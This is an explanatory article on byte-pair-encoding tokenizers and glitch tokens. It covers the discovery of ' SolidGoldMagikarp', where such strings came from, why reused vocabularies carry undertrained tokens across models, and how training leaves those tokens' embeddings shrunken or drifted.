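# Shared tokenizers and glitch tokens as accidental common vulnerabilities across language models

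## How text is cut into tokens

Before a large language model predicts how a text continues, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model processes these numbers rather than letters. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a particular model misread, misspell or ignore its input. Developers often borrow one another's vocabularies, so models from different companies may share glitch tokens by accident. Whether they do depends first on how entries get into a vocabulary and why developers reuse vocabularies across models.

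### Numbers instead of letters

A neural network does arithmetic, so text has to be converted into numbers before a network can process it. In *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) run the phrase "Hello world" through the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and get two numbers, 15496 and 995. The model uses each number as a label to look up a row in a large table, then computes with that row rather than the number itself. The number 995 doesn't indicate that the word has five letters or starts with a w. A model has to learn spelling indirectly, from training text in which people spell things out, and Karpathy and Turgutlu say this is why models have trouble with spelling and reversing strings.

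The labels also mean nothing outside their own vocabulary. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of the later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turns "Hello world!" into 9906, 1917 and 0, where 0 stands for the exclamation mark.

In both cases the token matches a whole word, but this holds only for common words. Cook finds that "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two, and "flugelhorn" is four (" fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). When he ran an English word list through the same tokenizer, 6,015 words came out as a single token, 37,012 as two and 26,283 as three. For ordinary English prose, where common words dominate, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token.

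Tokens are a compromise between whole words and single bytes, longer than a byte but usually shorter than a rare word. A list of whole words would never be complete. German speakers can form *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant) whether or not a dictionary has it, and names and program code are even harder to list. Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, and the standard encoding, UTF-8, represents every character with one to four bytes, so a vocabulary of 256 entries would cover all text in all scripts. But the sequences would be very long. A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 in GPT-2), and the computation required rises steeply with length. Catherine Arnett's *wHy DoNt YoU jUsT uSe ThE lLaMa ToKeNiZeR??* (2024) also reports that some languages need up to five times as many bytes as English for the same information.

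### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

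Their demonstration uses a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At the start the pair e+s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". So does s+t. Taking the pair counted first settles the tie in favour of "es". (Sennrich and colleagues also attach an end-of-word mark to each word, which adds a third pair at nine; the steps below leave the mark out.)

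| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

Four merges shrink the corpus from 79 tokens to 47 and grow the vocabulary from ten letters to fourteen entries. The first merge creates "es", and the second turns every "es" in the corpus into part of "est". BPE only adds entries, so "es" stays in the vocabulary even though the corpus no longer uses it. The same happens to "lo" once "low" exists. The letters l, o, s and t no longer occur alone either, so the corpus now uses only eight of the fourteen entries.

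The tokenizer keeps the leftovers because it needs them to cut up new text. It starts again from the smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them, so it has to form "es" before it can form "est". The leftovers can also be used in words outside the corpus. With these four merges, the tokenizer would cut the unseen word "lowest" into "low" and "est", and "does" into "d", "o" and "es".

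A token created on the way to a longer merge and seldom produced afterwards is usually called an intermediate fragment. Sennrich and colleagues mention one, "safeguar", in a footnote. Their merges had built it on the way to "safeguard", and then every occurrence in their training text had gone into the longer token. They found no such tokens in their test data and thought the problem was easy to fix by undoing the merge in question. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a survey of the vocabularies of openly available models, note that all the models they tested use BPE-based tokenizers, which keep the shorter tokens after a merge.

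Real vocabularies are built the same way as the toy example, but with many thousands of merges. GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten recent models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 128,256 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 248,320. A larger vocabulary produces shorter token sequences. It also includes rarer strings from the text the developers used to train the tokenizer, because each new merge joins the most frequent pair still left.

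GPT-2 also set the pattern of running BPE on bytes rather than characters. The vocabulary begins with the 256 byte values, so the tokenizer can represent any text, including Korean, emoji and damaged files. As a side effect, some tokens hold only part of a character and have no printable form. For example, a Chinese character takes three bytes, so BPE needs two merges to assemble it, and the first merge leaves behind a token holding two of the three bytes. Software that tries to display this token alone shows a replacement symbol (�).

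### What a space does

On its own, BPE would waste vocabulary entries on combinations such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". To prevent this, GPT-2's tokenizer first splits the text into chunks, each a run of letters, of digits or of punctuation, and BPE merges only within a chunk. A chunk may begin with one space, so "Hello world" splits into "Hello" and " world".

The same word can therefore have different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. In the vocabulary that Simon Willison searched for his weblog, " David" with a leading space is token 3271, and "David" without one is token 11006. The two tokens have separate rows in the table, and the model has to learn from its training text that they refer to the same name. Capital letters create further variants. In Cook's example, " world" is token 1917, while "World" at the start of a sentence is 10343.

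OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The tokens for the two ordinary words include the space before them, while "token" has no space because it sits in the middle of a longer word. Without the space before "is", those letters would fall into the same chunk as "tiktoken", and the tokenizer could not use the entry " is". Anyone testing how a model treats a particular vocabulary entry therefore has to reproduce its spacing exactly, or the model will receive different tokens.

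### The two tables inside the model

The row the model looks up for a token is the token's input embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers start at arbitrary values, and training adjusts them. If the vocabulary has *V* entries and each vector has *d* numbers, the input table has *V* × *d* numbers.

At the other end the model needs to choose the next token. Its layers have by then turned the input into a vector *h*, also of length *d*, and the model compares *h* with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, one for each vocabulary entry. The score of entry *j* is the dot product *h · u<sub>j</sub>*, where *u<sub>j</sub>* is that entry's output embedding. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

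*p<sub>j</sub>* = exp(*h · u<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*h · u<sub>k</sub>*)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so every entry affects every prediction, including entries that are never the right answer.

Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which are then called tied. Embeddings with two separate matrices are untied. Developers tie embeddings mostly to make the model smaller. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training models, reports that untied embeddings make up about 13% of the parameters of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but only 3% of one with 70 billion. In Hugging Face's own test, a tied model with 1.2 billion parameters did about as well as an untied one with 1.46 billion on every benchmark but one. Small models therefore tend to have tied embeddings and large ones untied, though Cohere's Command R+, with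 104 billion parameters, is listed as tied in Land and Bartolo's survey. A token that hardly ever occurs leaves a different trace in tied embeddings than in untied ones.

### Trained first, then frozen

Developers train the tokenizer before the language model, by counting pairs in a body of text. The model plays no part in the merging. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe the usual order of work. Developers collect text for the tokenizer, run BPE on it, and fix the vocabulary and merge rules. Then they run the model's own training text through the finished tokenizer and store the resulting numbers, after which they could discard the original text. The model's embedding table has one row for each vocabulary entry, even if that entry never appears in the stored numbers.

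Developers often deliberately train the tokenizer and the model on different text. The tokenizer's text is usually smaller, and its mix of languages affects which languages get long tokens. If it includes a lot of Japanese, BPE will make more merges for Japanese, and Japanese text will be split into fewer tokens. Developers may want this even when the model will be trained mainly on English. Land and Bartolo note that the tokenizer's text should ideally be representative of the model's. When it isn't, the vocabulary can include tokens for strings that were frequent in the tokenizer's text but are nearly absent from the model's, and BPE has no later step that would catch this.

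### Why developers reuse a tokenizer

A team that starts a new model can train a new tokenizer or reuse an old one. According to Hugging Face's guide, this practical choice depends on whether an existing vocabulary of the right size covers the languages and subjects the model needs. Reusing a tokenizer probably saves more labor than computing, since counting pairs takes little computing compared with training a large model. A team that trains its own has to choose the vocabulary size, assemble a balanced sample of text, write the splitting rule and test the result. Arnett suspects that many teams do not find the subject interesting. She counted 25 mentions of "tokenization" in a year's abstracts at the main conference on computational linguistics, compared with 1,103 of "benchmark".

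Software also makes reusing an existing vocabulary the easy default. Training programs commonly load a ready-made tokenizer from a file, as NVIDIA's *New Tokenizer System* describes for the company's own framework. Arnett adds that as developers converged on the design of Meta's Llama models, the tools around those models were designed for the Llama tokenizer, so developers reused it to stay compatible.

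She argues against reusing tokenizers. In her tests, tokenizers that she trained from scratch on a sample of the model's data compressed text better in every language in that data. Better compression makes training faster and cheaper, a benefit that few people consider when they reuse a tokenizer. Hugging Face's comparison of two vocabularies supports her view. GPT-2's English vocabulary breaks an Arabic passage into over a hundred fragments, while the multilingual vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 breaks it into far fewer.

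Developers who build on an existing model have much less choice. Everything the model has learned about " David" depends on row 3271 of its table. Under another vocabulary, row 3271 belongs to some other string, and the trained weights no longer fit their input. Replacing a tokenizer therefore means retraining at least part of the model, and developers plan ahead to avoid it. Land and Bartolo point out that many vocabularies contain spare entries, left unused so that later users can give them a purpose without changing the tokenizer. Companies do switch tokenizers between model generations. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, and according to the announcement that Willison quotes, the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. But a team that continues training from someone else's weights normally keeps the vocabulary that came with them or adds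 entries at the end. The old entries remain, including any that the team's own training text will never contain.

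## The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found their first glitch tokens in January 2023, while working on something else. Both were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and they reported the find in three posts on the forum LessWrong between 5 and 14 February. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, along with GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-3 and GPT-J both reused GPT-2's vocabulary.

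One of the tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp", had already drawn some attention on Twitter. On 2 February, the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) named it as a favourite, credited it to a user called nabla_theta, and invited readers to try getting GPT-3 to repeat it. Rumbelow and Watkins showed that it was one of more than a hundred glitch tokens.

### Odd tokens near the centre

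In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) set out to automatically generate the prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a given word. Gradient descent, the usual method for such a search, improves numbers in small steps. It doesn't work directly on tokens because there is nothing halfway between token 995 and token 996. They instead adjusted the input embeddings, keeping each one close to the embedding of a real token.

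This works only if tokens with related meanings have embeddings near one another. To check, they ran k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own average point, or centroid. Many of the clusters made sense. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the real token nearest to its centroid. The same few strings kept turning up for different clusters: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". Most of the time, these tokens did not belong to the cluster whose centroid they were nearest to.

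They first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the shortest vectors. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a token near this centroid can be closer to a cluster's average than the cluster's own members are, which would explain why the same tokens kept coming up. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.00 from the overall centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 from it.

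The strange tokens did not cluster near the centroid in every model. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, the follow-up post (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), compared GPT-J with the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are ordinary ones, such as " It" and " That", and the strange ones are about as far from it as any others. In GPT-2 small, many strange tokens do cluster around the centroid, but others, such as "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", are among the farthest from it. A search based only on closeness to the centroid would have missed those.

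They also tested whether these three models could copy the tokens. None had been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt showed three strings copied correctly and left the fourth for the model to complete. The table gives the results, with " TheNitrome" as an example of how the distances differ.

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Distance of " TheNitrome" | Glitch tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
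|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.54 | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.32 | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are a useful control because GPT-J copied every one of them, so unfamiliar text is not an obstacle in itself. The model receives a made-up string as several familiar tokens, but it receives " TheNitrome" as one token that it can't handle. Because GPT-2 XL did best, Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token harder to copy. Three models that also differ in size and training are not enough to tell.

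### "Please repeat the string"

When a web search turned up little about the strings, Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". With most of the other tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

ChatGPT was poorly suited to experiments because OpenAI kept changing it and users could not control its settings. The researchers moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and set its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At 0, the model should always choose the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

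They used twelve templates, all variations on "Please can you repeat back the string", some with single quotation marks and some with double. The quotation marks mattered because without them a space comes before the string, and " rawdownload" splits into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". With them, the model receives the single token 30905, which triggers the glitch.

They sorted the completions into ten loose classes. A common one was evasion, such as "I can't hear you." In others, the model gave a wrong word or substituted a different glitch token for the one in the prompt. Some completions were insults, such as "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot". Sometimes the model spelled out something unrelated, such as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline". The remaining classes included invented pronunciations, religious language and notices that the user lacked permission to see a page.

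The posts give almost no frequencies for these striking examples. The exception is " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that GPT models can repeat easily. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it appeared in about 15% of many thousands of completions, and they found no sign of it in GPT-2 or GPT-J. They suspected that it had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but OpenAI had not published them.

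The more ominous completions are easy to overinterpret. In the discussion under the second post, a reader gave a later GPT-3 model a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor describes itself. The model produced a boast about a powerful being. Without the tokens, the same prompt produced a sentence about a sentient being striving to reach its "highest potential", so the wording of the question probably accounts for most of the effect.

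The outputs also varied at temperature 0. For " guiActiveUn" the model wrote "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and results can differ slightly between runs. These differences normally don't affect the output, because one token scores well above the rest. But if a glitch token leaves several candidates with almost equal scores, a tiny difference determines which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Rumbelow and Watkins had heard from people familiar with GPT that such errors were known but rare, but they did not test their guess.

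### Searching the whole vocabulary

To make a fuller list, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. An automatic comparison that ignored capitals and quotation marks ruled out all but a few thousand. They then had ChatGPT copy the rest in lists of 50 and compared the copies with the originals. This left 374 tokens, which they divided into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused".

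The tokens that ChatGPT confused with other words are mostly pieces of familiar words. It turned "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". These tokens are probably intermediate fragments, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues noticed. ChatGPT would write such a fragment in the right context but not by itself. Rumbelow and Watkins set these aside and concentrated on the tokens that produced stalling, insults or invented words.

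They admitted that the dividing line was fuzzy. For example, "aterasu", a piece of the name Amaterasu, is among the 241 confused tokens in the second post but was later added to the first post's weird list, which grew to 141. The procedure also dropped any token that davinci-instruct-beta could repeat, even if ChatGPT could not. So 133 is the number of tokens that one improvised search found in two related models, not the total number of glitch tokens in the vocabulary.

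On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, because it could suddenly repeat the strings. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's web playground continued to mishandle them, especially davinci-instruct-beta. Those experiments have since ended too. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a January 2024 piece on "the final days of open GPT-3 research". *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) catalogues similar tokens found in those two newer models after about a day of searching.

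### Where the strings came from

The third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), also by Rumbelow and Watkins, deals with how such strings got into the vocabulary. By then people online were calling them "glitch tokens", which became the usual name.

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a member of the Reddit forum r/counting. Members count upwards together, one number per comment, and a chart called the Hall of Counters ranks the most prolific. The usernames SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida and Smartstocks all became tokens, as did davidjl123 without its digits.

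Many more of the tokens came from computer games. Ten came from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, several from Minecraft log files, and "PsyNetMessage" from Rocket League logs. A group of Japanese and English tokens came from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. One of these means "thirty-one", and a reader traced it to a dungeon sponsored by the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and related tokens are labels from a web shop's software. The researchers found them in the source code of a page that seemed to be selling an ivory or champagne-coloured dress.

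Most of these strings are machine-made or repeated mechanically, and BPE creates tokens for frequently repeated strings regardless of their meaning. The clearest example is "ÃÂ", a pair of characters that software produces when it misreads accented text. The vocabulary has tokens for this pair repeated 2, 4, 8, 16 and more times, because each merge joined two copies of the previous token. The LessWrong user Lao Mein later traced the longest of these tokens to a single website, where a few old comments contained more than 600,000 of these characters.

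Lao Mein's *Glitch Token Catalog* used a more systematic method than web searches. It counted how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, contained each token. Most known glitch tokens were rare. For example, "catentry", from an inventory format, occurred in 4 files and "EStreamFrame" in none. But ".[", which is common in Wikipedia references and in code, occurred in 20,604 files and was still on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of 141. Rarity therefore can't explain every token on the list, though the borderline cases include many punctuation marks like this one. OpenWebText also only approximates the text OpenAI used, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the string was absent from GPT-2's training text.

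The counts helped explain several puzzling tokens. The third post had predicted that " practition" would remain a mystery. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), Lao Mein explains that " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so the tokenizer uses " practition" only for misspellings, odd line breaks and rare forms such as "practitioning". Lao Mein found just 13 examples. The third post had also traced "natureconservancy" to a Canadian charity and "assetsadobe" tentatively to Adobe's design software. Lao Mein noticed that their token numbers, 41380 and 41383, are almost adjacent, and concluded that both came from copies of pages on nature.org, the American charity's site.

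That inference relies on BPE numbering its tokens in the order it creates them. Strings that occur equally often, for instance once on every page of the same site, get nearby numbers. The numbers also show part of the order in which BPE built a single name. " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so BPE completed the username one merge after building most of it. "GoldMagikarp" is 42202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" came 1,251 merges later, at 43453.

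Lao Mein's theory of this gap starts from the layout of a Reddit post, which can show the author's name twice, once as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" and once alone. The theory is that BPE first processed only enough of the posts to justify "GoldMagikarp", and added the full name after processing more. However, BPE doesn't process its text in stages, because it chooses every merge using counts from the whole corpus. The two forms of the name may explain the gap by themselves. There is no space before the name after "u/", so BPE treats it as a different string from " SolidGoldMagikarp". "GoldMagikarp" occurs in both, so it would have had the higher count and been merged first. The full name with its space would have been merged later, after the more frequent pairs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the company's original text.

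### What the discoverers could and couldn't explain

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a "possible, partial explanation". OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped off the web but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Counting threads, game logs and shop software may have been in the scraped text but missing from the training collection. The models would then have had little or no chance to learn what these tokens stand for. At this stage the explanation was a conjecture, based mainly on what the strings looked like.

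*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023), by two other LessWrong writers, janus and jdp, suggests a variant in which the strings were common in GPT-2's own training text and disappeared only from the later collections for GPT-3 and GPT-J. This fits the other evidence less well, since GPT-2 small copied only 18 of the 85 tokens, about as badly as GPT-J, and Lao Mein found several of the tokens missing from the recreation of GPT-2's text.

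In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins said they had no good argument for why neglected tokens should gather near the centroid. In the second, they suggested that the embeddings had barely moved from their arbitrary starting values, and that different starting values might be why GPT-2 XL showed the opposite pattern. A reader pointed out that GPT-J, unlike the two GPT-2 models, has untied embeddings, which might also affect its ability to repeat rare tokens. The behaviour of " newcom" remained unexplained, as did the origin of "?????-?????-", a token that davinci-instruct-beta had responded to with a particularly crude insult. Lao Mein found no occurrence of it in OpenWebText and could not trace it either.

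### Recognising a model by its mistakes

If these embeddings hardly move during training, a model's response to a neglected token depends on where that token's vector happened to start. janus and jdp therefore predicted that models would make similar mistakes if they shared a starting point and unrelated ones otherwise.

janus could test this on the models OpenAI sold in early 2023. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were "Instruct" models, made by training base models further to follow instructions. OpenAI didn't always disclose which base model an Instruct model came from. janus asked each Instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", sometimes supplying the first words of the answer, and noted a token that the model strongly favoured next. Then janus checked how probable that token was in each of five base models, given the same prompt. The last column of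 the table shows the highest base-model probability divided by the second highest.

| Instruct model | Favoured token | Its probability | Highest-scoring base model | Probability there | Lead over the next base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24% | ada | 0.30% | 1.5 times |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65% | babbage | 0.46% | 2.5 times |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 12% | curie | 2.79% | 388 times |
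| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002 | 32.04% | 856 times |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.84% | code-davinci-002 | 32.74% | 578 times |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67% | babbage | 0.02% | 2.5 times |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 23% | babbage | 0.07% | 1.3 times |

janus matched the first five with the base models shown and left the last two unmatched. The evidence is strong for the curie model and for text-davinci-002 and 003. In the latter two cases the answer was also known beforehand, so they serve as a check on the method. The base model code-davinci-002 produced both "disperse" and "distribute", and each of its descendants settled on one of the two: text-davinci-002 on "disperse", text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on "distribute".

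The matches for ada and babbage are much weaker. Babbage's 2.5-fold lead counted as a match for text-babbage-001, but the same lead did not count as a match for text-davinci-001. The model names seem to have influenced which leads counted, although janus reported similar results with other glitch tokens. One commenter asked for a measurement of how often such a test would give false matches, using models of known parentage. The experiment also provides little evidence about starting values themselves, because an Instruct model inherits all the trained weights of its base model, and that alone could make their mistakes alike.

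jdp hoped to use the same approach to detect, early in training, whether a model was going to generalise in a dangerous way. For the narrower matter of shared weaknesses, the results separate two things that a glitch token might carry from one model to another. OpenAI's GPT-3 models had GPT-2's old entries in common, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" disturbed the large and small ones alike. But the particular wrong word followed the weights: "distribute" and "disperse" were typical of code-davinci-002 and its descendants, while the other families produced something else. Judging by this small set of models from one company, a shared vocabulary can give two models the same trigger without giving them the same wrong answer.

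## What makes a token undertrained, and when it causes a glitch

If a vocabulary entry never occurs in the training text, training still changes its embeddings, but the model learns nothing about the string from these changes. The changes differ between the input and output tables, and they partly explain the embedding positions that puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins.

### The input embedding shrinks

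In each training step, a model predicts the next token at many positions in a batch of text, and the training program computes a gradient. For every number in the model, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would increase the error. The program then moves each number slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

Suppose the embeddings are untied. The model looks up only those rows of the input table that belong to tokens in the batch. An absent token's row has no effect on the predictions, so its gradient is zero. The only thing that moves it is weight decay, a common routine that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step to stop them growing too large. With learning rate *η* and decay strength *λ*, the row *e* of an absent token changes like this:

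*e* ← (1 − *ηλ*) *e*

After *T* steps the row has (1 − *ηλ*)<sup>*T*</sup> of its original length, or roughly exp(−*ηλT*). With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, each step removes 0.003% of the length and about 5% is left. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinking. If the rate fell evenly from 0.0003 to zero, about 22% would remain. The row's direction stays the same, so it ends up as a shorter copy of its arbitrary starting vector.

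The embeddings of rare tokens also shrink between occurrences. At the constant rate above, an embedding loses about 26% of its length over 10,000 steps without an occurrence, and each occurrence gives the gradient a chance to rebuild it. Undertraining is therefore a matter of degree. Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they had counts of every token in the training text, and found that the embeddings tracked those counts over the whole range, from absent tokens to the most common ones.

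If the trained vectors average to roughly zero, the centroid of the vocabulary is also near zero, and shrunken rows will gather around it. This would explain the position of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo found the token among the shortest 2% of GPT-J's input embeddings, which is compatible with Rumbelow and Watkins's observation that the strange tokens were not simply the shortest.

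Not every model follows this pattern, because developers apply weight decay differently. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two model families from EleutherAI, weight decay applies only to the embedding rows for tokens in the current batch, so the embedding of a token that never appears keeps its original length. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. A short embedding in GPT-NeoX or Pythia still suggests an undertrained token, but the reason is that embeddings usually start short, not that weight decay shrank them.

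Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, fi-le found about 936 tokens with unusually short embeddings in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. fi-le suggested that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk their embeddings. A commenter objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from decay. The tokens may well be untrained either way, since an embedding that training never updated would also still be short.

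### The output embedding drifts

The output embedding of an absent token does get a gradient, because every entry takes part in the softmax. If the right next token is *t*, the training error is −log *p<sub>t</sub>*. The gradient of this error for the output embedding *u<sub>j</sub>* is

(*p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*) *h*

where *h* is the model's internal vector at that position, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if *j* is the right token and 0 otherwise. For the right token the bracket is negative, so the step moves its embedding towards *h*. Every other embedding moves away from *h*, by *η p<sub>j</sub> h* in the simplest form of gradient descent. That lowers the token's score on the same *h* by *η p<sub>j</sub>* |*h*|².

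For a token that occurs in the training data, the moves toward and away balance once the model's average probability for it matches how often it appears. A token absent from the data is never the correct prediction, so its embedding only moves away, with weaker pushes as its predicted probability *p<sub>j</sub>* falls.

All absent tokens also move away from the same sequence of *h* vectors, so they drift together, away from the average *h*. Land and Bartolo, who take this point from earlier work by Biś and colleagues, suggest that the model can learn to include a constant component in *h* at every position. If the absent tokens' embeddings point in the opposite direction to that component, their scores will be very low whatever the text is about.

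Drift affects a token's probability only if it differs from the drift of other tokens, because moving every output embedding by the same vector would change every score equally and leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. Something like this shared movement seems to happen in Google's Gemma models, where Land and Bartolo found that all the output embeddings were very similar to one another.

In a model with tied embeddings, each token's row is both its input vector and its output vector. If a token is absent from the training data, its row gets no gradient as an input, but training still pushes it at every step to make the token a less likely output. The row therefore doesn't fade towards zero, and moves in the same direction as the rows of other absent tokens. When a user later types the token, the model receives a vector that training has shaped only to make the token an unlikely output,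 and that is similar to those of other absent tokens.

This supports the reader's suggestion that tying might matter to Rumbelow and Watkins's comparison. It doesn't explain why the strange tokens sit near the centroid in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 XL, because both models use tying.

### From a neglected embedding to a wrong answer

To copy a token, a model has to identify it in the input and produce it in the output, and undertraining can damage either ability. If the token's input embedding carries no information, the model has to infer the missing word from the rest of the prompt. It also can't spell the string with smaller tokens, because no training text showed how this token is spelled. The model may also give the token such a low output score that it doesn't produce it even when instructed to.

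A model can learn to handle a token as input without learning to predict it. Markers that developers place only at the start of a text are well trained as inputs, but the model never has to predict them. Land and Bartolo found that the start-of-text marker in Jamba, a model from AI21, had clearly occurred in training, yet the model never assigned it a probability above about one in a hundred million.

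### How neglected entries get into a vocabulary

Apart from vocabulary size, the most important source of undertrained tokens is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. In something close to a natural experiment, Land and Bartolo tested the roughly 2% of each model's tokens that looked least trained. They counted a token as confirmed undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompts strongly called for it.

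In two pairs of models that share a vocabulary, the model trained on different text from its tokenizer has more confirmed undertrained tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer on the same collection as the model, and only 10 of 993 candidates were confirmed. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178 confirmed tokens. GPT-2 XL has 67, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but not its training text, has 200. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so the training text may not explain the whole gap.

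Intermediate fragments arise even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. Meta's Llama 2 has a token " gepublic", left over from building the Dutch word " gepubliceerd" ("published"). Rakuten's Japanese extension of a Mistral model has a token for 稲田大学, the last four characters of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University), which is rarely useful without the first character.

When BPE works on bytes, some of the leftover tokens are pieces of characters. For example, several tokens in Cohere's Command R encode parts of an English flag emoji. Land and Bartolo traced them to an open-source program for processing Wikipedia pages that converted flag images into emoji.

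Some single-byte tokens are undertrained because they never appear in tokenized text. UTF-8 never uses 13 of the 256 byte values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 has at least 13 tokens that valid text can't produce. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma also have byte tokens for ordinary English letters, which are never used because they duplicate the normal tokens for those letters.

Leaving bytes out of the vocabulary can also cause problems. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, describes three tokenizers trained only on English that lack every byte absent from their training sample, so they can't represent text containing those bytes. The tokenizer of the code model StarCoder2 lacks one byte that no currently defined character uses, and replaces it with the end-of-text marker if it appears.

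Developers also add entries by hand. Command R has more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that its tokenizer never produces. Stability AI used OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary for StableLM2 but split numbers into single digits, which left all the multi-digit tokens unused. Some manually added entries are better trained than expected. Markers that should never occur in ordinary text often do, probably because guides and code about language models mention them.

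Mistakes in preparing text can create tokens too. The Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that a program mishandled the code for a new line, "\n", and left its letter n stuck to the next word.

A single document can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2 published the text they used for its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens to their exact origin. Several came from a file that repeats a long run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another file, which lists solutions to a Wordle game by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German. BPE counts a pair's total occurrences regardless of how many documents contain it, so a thousand repetitions in one file count as much as one occurrence in each of a thousand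 files.

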